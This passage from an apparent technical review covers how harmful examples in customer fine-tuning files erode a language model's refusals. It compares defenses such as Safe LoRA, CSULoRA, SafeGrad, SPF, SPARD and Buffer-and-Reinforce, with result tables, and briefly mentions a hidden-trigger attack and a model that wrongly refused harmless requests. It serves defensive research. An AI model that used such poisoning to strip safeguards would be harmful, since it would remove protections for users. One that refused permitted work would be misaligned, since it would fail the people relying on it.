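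Suppose the energies are 10 inside both subspaces, 20 in each of the mixed blocks and 50 outside both. Then $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 15, and the method keeps 43% of each mixed block and 23% of the block outside both. CSULoRA can also remove nearly all of an update, since it would keep only about 5% of one that lay entirely outside both subspaces. Finally, the method replaces the result with the nearest update of the original LoRA rank, so it takes up no more storage than before.

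Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench by searching answers for refusal phrases. They measured usefulness with IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. Besides the methods already described, they tested Safe Pruning LoRA, which removes the layers of an update that seem likely to harm safety, and RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the finished model.

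| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, ASR | Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | Gemma-3-4B, ASR | Gemma-3-4B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No customer training | 2.69 | 73.57 | 2.50 | 76.50 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.58 | 82.96 | 48.85 | 84.42 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12 | 80.89 | 4.04 | 85.06 |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | 52.31 | 81.21 | 50.19 | 86.77 |
| SaLoRA | 40.58 | 81.59 | 54.62 | 85.00 |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 71.54 | 81.77 | 49.23 | 84.39 |
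| RESTA | 5.19 | 66.47 | 6.54 | 63.57 |
| CSULoRA | 1.73 | 79.20 | 1.35 | 85.78 |

CSULoRA had the lowest attack success rate on both models. It kept all of the customer's improvement on Gemma and about 60% of it on Llama. The search for refusal phrases may make some methods look safer than they are, because it counts "this is illegal" as a refusal even if the answer goes on to comply. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

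Safe LoRA, an older method, worked well on Gemma but did nothing for safety on Llama at the same threshold of 0.5. At 0.35, the value Hsu and colleagues had used for Llama-2, it replaced very few matrices and had almost no effect. A provider therefore can't reuse one model's threshold on another. SaLoRA, another older method, had been tested on harmless data and did poorly once the fine-tuning file contained harmful examples. In this test, its subspace came from only 64 safety examples, far fewer than Li and colleagues used. As with Lisa, these comparisons come from researchers with competing methods. Tests that hold usefulness equal across methods come later.

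SafeMERGE, a related method, merges selected layers of the customized model with those of an aligned model. Like Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, it can repair a model after training, when the provider already knows how much damage the customer's data did.

| Method | When it acts | What it suppresses | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | After training | Most of the update in selected matrices | Base and aligned checkpoints |
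| AsFT | During training | Movement outside the alignment direction | Both checkpoints, or harmful examples |
| SaLoRA | During training | Output changes along directions used for refusals | About 300 harmful prompts with refusals |
| GuardSpace | During training | Responses to inputs like those from harmful prompts | A few hundred harmful prompts |
| CSULoRA | After training | Part of the update outside the main directions of $V$ | Base and aligned checkpoints |

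### Does safety have its own subspace?

All of these methods assume that a provider can, at least partly, restrict refusals and the customer's task separately. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They experimented on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Their first candidate for the safety subspace was the leading directions of $V$. They built a second candidate by training the base models only on safe answers, to separate safety training from general instruction tuning.

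They first trained models on either math problems or harmful examples and measured how much of each update fell inside the subspace. The share grew in proportion to the size of the subspace and was about the same for both kinds of data, although Safe LoRA and AsFT suggest that harmful updates would lie away from the alignment directions.

They then kept only the part of the update inside the subspace, much as Safe LoRA is supposed to do. The training data for the runs below were 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples. Each cell gives math accuracy and then harmfulness, which GPT-4o mini rated from 1 to 5. The runs in the last two columns kept half of the possible directions.

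| Model | Before training | Whole update | Alignment directions only | Random directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 / 1.55 | 0.60 / 2.16 | 0.55 / 1.80 | 0.52 / 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.73 / 1.99 | 0.65 / 1.69 | 0.64 / 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 / 1.30 | 0.81 / 1.96 | 0.75 / 1.60 | 0.75 / 1.48 |

Keeping the alignment directions produced more harm than keeping random directions on all three models, when it should have produced less if the alignment directions were safe. Ponkshe and colleagues interpret the leading directions as ones in which any change strongly affects behavior, whether for good or bad.

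Removing the alignment directions from the mixed update did not help either. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when random directions were removed, and math accuracy fell faster. None of the individual layers tested separated safety from learning. Starting from a model whose safety training used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also did not help.

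A safety subspace might still exist somewhere other than in the leading directions of $V$. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates with each other. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold the main directions of two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ columns, their overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

which is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment and harmful training both affect refusals, so their updates should overlap the most if refusals had a subspace of their own. Instead, the math and harmful updates overlapped the most. With the models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between the math update and the safety update.

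In their last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues ran math problems and two sets of harmful prompts through the models and compared the activations. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for the math problems. This is the weakest part of their case, because two groups of activations can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmful prompts give the activations (1, 5) and (1, −5), and harmless ones give (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, but the sign of the first number separates harmful from harmless. Li and colleagues' probes and the refusal direction that Du and colleagues used are linear classifiers of this kind, and they work on real models.

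The experiments on weights are much stronger evidence, but mainly against methods that build their subspace from $V$. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their own subspace only a proxy for safety. The evidence applies less to GuardSpace, which needs only enough room outside the protected directions for the customer's task, not a subspace specific to safety. Its projection removed nearly all of the harm on math problems with little loss of accuracy, which conflicts with Ponkshe and colleagues' broader conclusion that such defenses will probably reduce usefulness about as much as harm.

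### Safety training that leaves other abilities alone

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained three models to refuse, using only 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, and compared LoRA with training all the weights. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LoRA cut the success rate of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection from 40.1% to 7.8% and lowered accuracy on a math test from 71.2% to 70.2%. Training all the weights cut the jailbreak rate to nearly zero but lowered math accuracy to 60.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training all the weights reduced MMLU accuracy from 54.5% to 9.3%, partly because the model refused harmless requests. LoRA reduced it only to 53.5%, though on Mistral-7B the drop with LoRA was larger, from 56.8% to 53.4%.

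Mou and colleagues report that the LoRA safety update occupies a subspace largely at right angles to the main directions of the original weights, and that this is less true of LoRA updates for code or finance. In their view, this geometry is why the model can learn to refuse without disturbing its existing abilities.

This is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings, because Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare safety updates with other updates. Both groups' findings would be true of a model with three directions in which existing abilities use only the first, and safety training and customer training both move the model along the third. The safety update would be at a right angle to the existing abilities but would overlap completely with the customer's update, so the customer could erase the refusals.

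A small update is also likely to be nearly at a right angle to the original weights by chance. The formula Ponkshe and colleagues use for chance overlap gives a random rank-8 update an expected overlap of only about 2% with the 100 leading directions of a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The comparison with code and finance is therefore better evidence than the right angle that safety is special. The order of training also differs from that of a hosted service, where the model is trained on the customer's data after safety training.

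The missing measurement is the overlap between a LoRA safety update and the customer updates that follow it. A provider that trained refusals with LoRA could measure it on its own fine-tuning jobs. The provider would also have a better alignment matrix, because $V$ would contain only the changes from safety training. The rank of $V$ would be no higher than that of the LoRA update, so the exact projection would no longer be the identity. Protecting those few directions would restrict the customer's fine-tuning very little. But it might not preserve refusals for long, because Lu and colleagues found that even rank-1 updates with a random, frozen $A$ could make a model harmful.

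## Correcting conflicting gradients at each training step

A safety subspace that the provider computes once can become outdated as the weights change, so the provider can instead recompute the safety direction at every training step. This requires the customer's gradient $g_c$ and a second gradient $g_s$, computed from the safety loss on alignment data. A step against $g_c$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the safety loss by about $-\eta\, g_c \cdot g_s$. If the dot product is negative, the gradients conflict, and the customer's update would increase the safety loss.

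Gradient surgery removes the conflicting part before the weights move:

$$g_c' = g_c - \frac{g_c \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s.$$

Suppose the customer's gradient is (1, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so an ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights by (−0.1, 0.1) and raises the safety loss by about 0.1. The corrected gradient is (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0). It moves the weights by (−0.1, 0), and the safety loss has no slope in that direction. The customer's loss still falls, but by about 0.1 instead of 0.2.

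### The first-order limit

The correction protects the safety loss only to first order, because it accounts for the slope and ignores the curvature. Suppose the safety loss is $y + 10x^2$, which has a curvature of 20 along the x-axis. At the origin its gradient is (0, 1), as in the example. The corrected step to (−0.1, 0) still raises the loss by 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

If $c_s$ is the largest curvature of the safety loss, a corrected step can raise that loss by up to

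$$\frac{c_s\,\eta^2}{2}\,\|g_c'\|^2.$$

With a curvature of 20, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, this comes to 0.1 per step.

Whether the damage accumulates depends on the directions of the steps. In the example, the safety gradient after the first step is (−2, 1), so the software detects the slope along the first axis, and a second step with the same customer gradient adds only 0.004 to the safety loss. But a model has billions of weights, and each step can go in a new direction where the safety loss is curved but has no slope. Ten steps of length 0.1 along ten such axes would add 1.0 in total, and the software would never detect a conflict.

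*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* proves the bound for a single step and derives another for the expected rise over $T$ steps:

$$c_s\,\eta\left[L_{\text{cust}}(w_0) - L_{\text{cust}}(w_T)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_s\,c\,\eta^3\sigma^2\,T,$$

where $c$ is the largest curvature of the customer's loss and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise from training on small batches. The first part depends on how much the customer's loss falls, so it stops growing once the model has learned the task. The second grows with every step. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves the first part, for the same fall in the customer's loss, and cuts the second to a quarter.

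These bounds assume plain gradient descent, but the experiments below used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step separately. For example, a corrected gradient of (1, −1) is at a right angle to a safety gradient of (1, 1). If AdamW rescales the step to (0.5, −1), its dot product with the safety gradient becomes −0.5 and the conflict returns. A provider could avoid this by correcting the optimizer's final step instead of the gradient.

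### SafeGrad

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, correct the customer's gradient when it conflicts and then add the safety gradient to the update:

$$g = g_c' + \rho\, g_s.$$

The second term acts as an ordinary safety penalty, so SafeGrad combines a penalty with gradient surgery. The safety loss is the KL divergence between the aligned model and the model in training, measured on alignment data. When fine-tuning starts, the two models are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The first step is therefore the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on the customer's data.

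Yi and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion weights, using rank-8 LoRA, 1,000 customer examples, 100 alignment examples and $\rho = 1$. Each job ran for 1,000 steps. The table gives harmful scores for Gemma-3-4B on the SST2 task, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The last column is the average over five poison ratios.

| Method | 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful | Accuracy (%) |
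|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.9 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 24.2 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 36.5 | 44.5 | 94.1 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad averaged 2.9 on Llama-3-8B and 5.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. At a poison ratio of 25%, its score on Gemma stayed low throughout fine-tuning, while the scores of Lisa and SafeInstr kept rising. The alignment data and the harmful training data came from the same enriched version of BeaverTails, and the test requests also came from BeaverTails, so the experiment is weak evidence of how these methods handle unfamiliar kinds of request.

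The surgery may not explain most of the improvement. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient of −0.05 at a poison ratio of 25%, and −0.16 when the whole file was harmful. At those similarities, the correction removes a component only 5% or 16% as long as the customer's gradient. The added safety gradient could matter more. The choice of safety loss clearly matters, since with ten alignment examples the harmful score was 4.6 using the KL divergence and 31.5 using cross-entropy on written refusals. Running the same KL penalty without the correction would show how much the surgery adds.

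SafeGrad uses more memory and time than ordinary training because it needs a second gradient and the outputs of an aligned reference model. Yi and colleagues measured memory multiplied by time for a 1,000-step job, and SafeGrad used 27.7 gigabyte-hours, compared with 7.3 for ordinary training and 18.3 for Lisa. The cross-entropy version needs no reference model and used 14.4 gigabyte-hours, but at a poison ratio of 20% its harmful score was 11.7, compared with 4.4 for the version with the reference model.

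### Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning

Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF), which the same paper that proves the bounds introduced in January 2026, removes several directions at once and never adds a safety gradient. Each step runs as follows:

1. Compute the customer's gradient on a batch, and the safety gradient on one fixed example, a request to bypass safety checks with a short refusal.
2. If the dot product is zero or positive, take an ordinary step.
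3. If it is negative, find the leading left singular vectors of the safety gradient $G_s$ for each weight matrix. These columns of $U$ are the output directions in which the safety gradient is strongest.
4. Replace the customer's gradient $G_c$ for that matrix with $(I - UU^\top)\,G_c$, and take the step.

The projection has the same form as SaLoRA's, but the software recomputes $U$ whenever it detects a conflict.

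Ten directions per matrix were enough to bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, and using 100 or more noticeably reduced math accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top ten directions held 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for math and 35% for database queries. The leading directions from one safety example overlapped by more than 0.8 with those from a full batch. So few directions may suffice partly because refusals are short. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-1 matrix per token, so a short exchange cannot produce a high-rank gradient.

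Keeping only the leading directions can leave some conflict. If $G_s$ is diag(3, 1) and $G_c$ is diag(−1, −1), their dot product is −4. Removing the first direction from $G_c$ leaves diag(0, −1), whose dot product with $G_s$ is still −1.

The researchers trained three models for five epochs and measured the ASR on HEx-PHI with the HarmBench classifier. The arrows run from ordinary training to SPF:

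| Customer data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 1.9 | 98.5 → 24.0 | 98.8 → 12.4 |
| Math problems | 7.6 → 0.0 | 29.4 → 1.8 | 14.5 → 0.3 |
| Database queries | 28.5 → 0.0 | 34.5 → 4.2 | 21.8 → 1.5 |

SPF kept accuracy on the math and database tasks within half a point of ordinary training. On a mixture of the math and harmful data, it lowered Llama's attack success rate (ASR) from 97.4 to 0 and increased training time by 28%. If the researchers combined the two files in full, only about 1.3% of that mixture was harmful.

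The safety gains on harmless data look suspiciously large. Training Mistral on math with SPF made it more than 20 points safer than it was at the start, although SPF only removes parts of the customer's gradient. The paper attributes such gains to customer steps that happen to improve safety, but it also finds that math gradients mostly conflict with safety, so the result needs independent confirmation.

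The paper also reports that SPF remains effective in long fine-tuning jobs. When Llama was trained on the 100 harmful examples, Lisa's ASR rose from 12.0 after 5 epochs to 55.8 after 20, while SPF's ASR approached zero. But at the stated batch size of 64, 20 epochs on 100 examples take only 40 steps. Twenty epochs on the math data take about 2,340 steps, which is a better test of accumulated damage, though not of resistance to harmful examples.

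### SPARD

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, let the customer's step go ahead and repair the damage afterward. The software takes an ordinary step to $w^+$ and measures the safety loss there on one alignment example. If the loss is no higher than a limit $\tau$, the weights stay at $w^+$. Otherwise the software moves them to

$$w^+ - \alpha\, g_s, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{L_{\text{safe}}(w^+) - \tau}{\|g_s\|^2},\; \eta_s\right),$$

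where $g_s$ is the safety gradient at $w^+$ and $\eta_s$ caps the correction. Without the cap, this is the shortest move that would bring the loss down to $\tau$ if the loss were a straight slope.

Because SPARD measures the loss itself, it can also respond to damage from curvature. In the earlier example, the step to (−0.1, 0) raised the safety loss to 0.1. With $\tau = 0$ and no cap, $\alpha$ is 0.1/5 = 0.02, and the correction moves the parameters to (−0.06, −0.02), where the loss is 0.016.

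In practice, the cap probably limits most corrections. Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.2 and $\eta_s$ to 0.00005. If the safety loss is 0.5, the full correction applies only when the safety gradient is longer than about 77. With a shorter gradient, SPARD takes an ordinary training step on the alignment example. It therefore enforces the safety limit to first order only when the cap does not take effect. Removing the cap lowered the average ASR on Qwen2.5-7B from 9.5 to 5.0 but cut math accuracy from 85.8% to 81.9%.

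SPARD also chooses which alignment examples to use, in a quantity equal to 3% of the customer's file. Each candidate gets a relevance score $q$, its similarity to the closest customer example. The software looks for a set that makes

$$\prod_i q_i^{2\beta}\,\det(K)$$

large, where $K$ contains the similarities between the chosen examples and $\beta$ is 4. The determinant shrinks when the examples resemble each other. For two examples with a similarity of 0.9 it is 0.19, and with a similarity of 0.5 it is 0.75. A varied pair with relevance scores of 0.90 therefore beats a repetitive pair with scores of 0.95, by about 0.139 to 0.084. With the same training method, random selection gave an average ASR of 15.9 on Qwen, choosing only the most relevant examples gave 16.5, and balancing relevance with variety gave 9.5.

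Chen and colleagues tested SPARD on math problems, adding one harmful example for every ten ordinary ones, so about 9% of each file was harmful. They averaged the ASR over four sources of harmful data and counted an answer as a successful attack if GPT-4o mini graded it above 2 out of 5. Each cell gives the ASR and then math accuracy:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No customer training | 19.0 / 77.7 | 30.6 / 62.3 |
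| Ordinary training | 87.9 / 86.8 | 91.4 / 72.3 |
| Lisa | 19.1 / 78.5 | 24.2 / 65.0 |
| SafeGrad | 30.2 / 85.7 | 71.8 / 64.3 |
| SPARD | 9.5 / 85.8 | 12.1 / 71.2 |

SPARD kept most of the customer's improvement, while Lisa prevented nearly all of it on Qwen. SPARD added 8.1% to training time, compared with 54.2% for SafeGrad. However, the alignment examples, the harmful training data and the test requests all came from the same four collections, and two of those are reworded versions of the others. The selection step can therefore find alignment examples that closely match the attack. A provider facing an unfamiliar attack could not count on having such examples.

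SafeGrad did far worse here than in its own math experiments on Gemma, where its harmful score averaged 3.8. The two sets of experiments used different models, judges and data. Chen and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.00005, five times that of Yi and colleagues. The bound on damage from a single corrected step is 25 times as high at that rate, so a provider should test gradient surgery at the highest learning rate it intends to allow. SPARD's own math jobs ran for ten epochs and took about four and a half hours. The table scores only the finished models, so it doesn't show whether the ASR was still rising when training ended.

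### OASIS

*OASIS* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also uses projections to avoid gradient conflict, but apparently before the customer's job. Tang and colleagues present it as an improvement on alignment-stage defenses, which disturb the model during safety training to make it more robust. They argue that the usual disturbances can conflict with harmful gradients and so help the model learn harmful behavior. OASIS makes the disturbances orthogonal to those gradients and concentrates training on the layers that matter most to safety. They report that it lowers the harmful score by about 60% compared with competing methods, on four models and three customer tasks. OASIS is closer to Vaccine than to SafeGrad, and a provider could combine it with any of the corrections above.

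### Damage without conflict

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, even the harmless examples with the least apparent gradient conflict weakened refusals. This casts doubt on the premise of gradient surgery, that conflict causes the damage.

Researchers also disagree about whether harmless data conflict with safety. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.02 on a harmless file and concluded that there was no conflict. In the SPF experiments, similarities were mostly negative for math and database queries. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that both harmful examples and math problems pushed the first 16 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct against a safety direction. These groups used different models and definitions of the safety direction. An average near zero can also include individual steps that conflict strongly.

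Curvature may reconcile the findings. Safety training leaves the safety loss near a minimum, where the slope is close to zero and movement in almost any direction raises the loss. Fine-tuning on harmless data could therefore weaken refusals with hardly any measurable conflict between gradients. Direct conflict probably matters more when the data is openly harmful, since Yi and colleagues found that the cosine similarity became steadily more negative as the poison ratio rose.

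A provider that already computes both gradients could estimate how much each cause contributes by comparing the change in safety loss predicted from the gradients at each step with the actual change. If the safety loss consistently rises more than predicted, gradient surgery cannot prevent the extra damage, but a smaller learning rate should reduce it.

### Saturating harmful gradients with a temporary adapter

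Ham and colleagues take the opposite approach by making the model harmful during the customer's job, so that harmful examples change it little. Cross-entropy loss produces only small gradients on tokens that are already probable, and a model that readily complies already gives harmful answers high probability. This shrinks the gradients without anyone having to identify the harmful examples, whereas Nguyen and colleagues have to identify suspicious examples to give them less weight.

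Before opening the service, the provider trains a LoRA update, BufferLoRA, on 5,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. It attaches the frozen BufferLoRA to the aligned model and trains a separate update on the customer's data. It then removes BufferLoRA and keeps the customer's update. In the gradient measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gradients almost stopped pushing against the safety direction when BufferLoRA was attached, while the gradients for math in the later layers stayed about as large.

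The full method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, adds a second prepared update that restores refusals. The provider trains this update, with BufferLoRA attached, to make the model refuse. After the customer's fine-tuning job, the provider reduces the parts of the second update that overlap with the customer's update, then averages the two. The table shows harmful scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 customer examples, judged by BeaverTails' moderation model. The last column shows math accuracy at a poison ratio of 10%.

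| Method | 0% harmful | 10% | 50% | 100% | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.0 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| Lisa | 14.7 | 29.9 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 20.0 | 26.6 | 41.6 | 53.2 | 73.3 |
| Security Vector | 24.3 | 22.1 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 71.3 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 76.6 |

Security Vector (Zhou et al., 2024) also attaches a harmful module during training. Both methods gave nearly the same harmful score at every poison ratio, as expected from the saturation argument. This test is harder than SPARD's in one respect, because the provider's and customer's harmful examples came from different collections.

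With 10% harmful data, BufferLoRA alone lowered the harmful score from 75.2 to 18.0. The refusal update alone lowered it further, to 9.6, but left math accuracy at 67.3%. Using both without reducing the overlap gave a score of 4.7 and an accuracy of 74.0%, so adding BufferLoRA to the refusal update mainly improves performance on the customer's task. The averaging step also halves the customer's update, and Kim and colleagues had found that mixing in the original weights restores some refusals by itself.

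The two updates took 30 minutes to prepare and added no time or memory use to each customer's training run. The final merge took 15 seconds.

The protection depends on how well BufferLoRA has already learned the behavior in the customer's file. When Ham and colleagues trained both prepared updates on only 100 examples, the final harmful score was 20.8 instead of 8.4. A customer might still create large gradients by teaching the model something BufferLoRA does not already produce, such as harmful answers in response to a secret trigger. Ham and colleagues also warn that the method could work less well on models that are harder to jailbreak, and they tested no model with more than 13 billion weights. The provider has to guard BufferLoRA, because anyone who obtained it along with the model's weights could switch off the refusals immediately.

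## Choosing a constraint and testing the trained model

Every method in the previous sections needs something from the provider, such as a set of refusals or an older checkpoint. Before testing anything, a provider can therefore rule out the methods whose requirements it can't meet.

| What the provider has | Methods it can use | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Only the aligned model | Lower learning rate, fixed-anchor penalty, mixing in the original weights, Constrained SFT | The customer's task may suffer, and Constrained SFT mostly protects the first five tokens |
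| A checkpoint from before alignment | Safe LoRA, CSULoRA, AsFT | Thresholds don't carry over from one model to another |
| Harmful requests without answers | SBR, GuardSpace | Unfamiliar kinds of request may get less protection |
| Alignment data (harmful requests with refusals) | Mixed-in refusals, Lisa, SaLoRA, SafeGrad, SPF, SPARD | Same as above |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | SAP, Buffer-and-Reinforce | The provider has to guard this material |
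| Memory for a reference model | KL penalty, SafeGrad | Training all the weights requires a second copy of the model |
| LoRA training only | Any of the above | A low rank does not protect refusals by itself |
| Training of all the weights | Fixed-anchor penalty, KL penalty, Constrained SFT, SBR, gradient correction | Safe LoRA, CSULoRA, SaLoRA and GuardSpace are designed for LoRA updates |
| Less than 10% extra time per job | Safe LoRA, CSULoRA, Buffer-and-Reinforce, Lisa, SBR, SPARD | Some of these need preparation before the service opens |
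| Jobs at least twice as long | SafeGrad, SAP, chance-constrained training (below) | The customer or the provider pays for the extra time |

The methods in the first row cost very little, so a more elaborate method should have to beat them at their best settings.

The training time a method adds depends on the software. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) timed several methods on one GPU with Qwen-3.5-4B. An ordinary training step took 137 milliseconds, compared with 139 for Lisa, 335 for SafeGrad and 526 for AsFT. SafeGrad also raised memory use from 14.5 to 26.1 gigabytes. It more than doubled the step time here but added only 54% to training time in the SPARD experiments, so a provider should time the methods on its own machines.

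### Setting the strength

Most constraints have an adjustable strength, such as the weight of a penalty or the threshold in Safe LoRA. A provider can train on the same file at several strengths, starting with values a factor of ten apart, plot the harmful score against accuracy on the customer's task, and then try more values in the useful range. Methods that edit a finished update take less compute to test this way, because the provider trains only once.

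A harmful score is hard to interpret without the accuracy. Entesari and Fazlyab trained Qwen-3.5-4B on 1,000 examples, a mix of GSM8K math problems and harmful examples. The table shows percentages averaged over three training runs, with their own method in the last row.

| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Math accuracy | Harmful score, 50% harmful data | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
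| Aligned model, no customer training | 35.0 | 17.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary training | 47.0 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| Vaccine | 63.6 | 49.8 | 69.7 | 37.8 |
| Booster | 56.5 | 46.0 | 71.5 | 42.7 |
| Lisa | 42.0 | 37.7 | 53.2 | 29.0 |
| SaLoRA | 46.9 | 68.3 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| SafeGrad | 41.5 | 62.3 | 49.5 | 54.2 |
| AsFT | 36.7 | 15.3 | 34.8 | 13.8 |
| Safe LoRA | 35.4 | 14.7 | 35.8 | 13.5 |
| Chance-constrained training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

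Safe LoRA and AsFT look like the safest methods at a poison ratio of 5%, but their models stayed safe because they didn't learn the customer's math task. They did slightly worse at math than the model with no customer training.

The results in such a table can be compared with a simple baseline, in which the provider sends a random half of all prompts to the aligned model and the rest to the ordinarily trained one. This would keep half of the customer's gain and prevent half of the damage, so a constraint is worth using only if it does better. At 5% harmful data, SafeGrad kept 92% of the gain and prevented 46% of the damage. Chance-constrained training kept 45% and prevented 70%. Lisa kept 42% and prevented 42%, which is worse than the baseline on both measures.

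However, the table shows each method at only one strength. Lisa ran with a proximal strength of 0.01, while the default in its own paper was 1, so the table may understate its performance. A fair comparison would tune every method to the same accuracy, say 90% of the ordinary gain, and then compare harmful scores. Few comparisons do this. Hossain and colleagues did at least search for good defense settings in the *TamperBench* experiments, with 30 trials each for Booster and a version of TAR.

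A provider should not assume that a stronger penalty is safer. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of one penalty on Llama-3.1-8B. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.5 cut the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 47.2%, but raising it to 3.0 increased the rate to 92.4%. A provider that tested only the two lower weights would have wrongly expected 3.0 to be safer still. They used one random seed per setting, so part of this may be chance variation between training runs.

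The provider should choose the constraint's strength using one set of harmful requests and report the result on another. If it tries 20 settings on the same requests, the best score will probably be partly due to luck.

### Safe LoRA at useful levels of accuracy

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily and then measure safety on models that nobody would deploy. The papers on Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, for example, used different layers, ranks, learning rates, numbers of epochs, test requests and judges. Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing the settings that give the best accuracy on the customer's task, as a customer would, and measuring the safety of the resulting model.

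They compared ordinary LoRA with Safe LoRA on two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The five training datasets were all harmless. Four had answers that software could check: GSM8K, science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and yes/no reading questions (BoolQ). The fifth was Alpaca. For each model and dataset, they tried two ranks and two choices of layers and tested the model after each of five epochs.

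Safety tests used 1,840 harmful requests from four sources. Llama Guard 3 decided whether each answer was harmful. For Safe LoRA, the researchers reported both the most accurate version and the safest one. Each cell below gives task accuracy and then the percentage of harmful answers:

| Model and task | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
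| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Science10k | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 78.2 / 27.0 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 85.9 / 5.8 | 84.8 / 4.5 |

The first row shows why the choice of version matters. The safest version of Safe LoRA gained less than 4 points on math, while ordinary LoRA gained more than 22. The most accurate version kept nearly all of ordinary LoRA's gain and still cut harmful answers by half.

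The ranking of the two methods changed on Science10k, where the most accurate version of Safe LoRA was less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA for both models with 8 billion weights. Over all 16 combinations of model and checkable task, the most accurate version of Safe LoRA gave fewer harmful answers than LoRA in 11 and more in five, though two of these differences were below 0.1 points. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe Safe LoRA as safer but less capable on the Llama models. Their figures for Llama-3.1-8B don't fit that description on science or yes/no questions, where the most accurate version of Safe LoRA was more harmful than LoRA.

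The 48.7% for Qwen3-4B on ARC is probably mostly due to errors by the judge. After training on single-letter answers, models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies unsafe. It flagged one reply of "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence. In the Lisa experiments, one-word replies seem to have had the opposite effect, making a model look safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, to catch incoherent answers. They also suggest rewriting the safety requests in the format of the customer's task, such as multiple choice.

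The choice of requests and judge changed other conclusions. After GSM8K training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on requests from SORRY-Bench and less safe on the clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. For models trained on Alpaca, a second judge, which checks only whether the model complied, flagged a larger share of answers than Llama Guard did, because the models sometimes complied without giving a harmful answer. For the smallest model, harmfulness fell over the five epochs while compliance rose.

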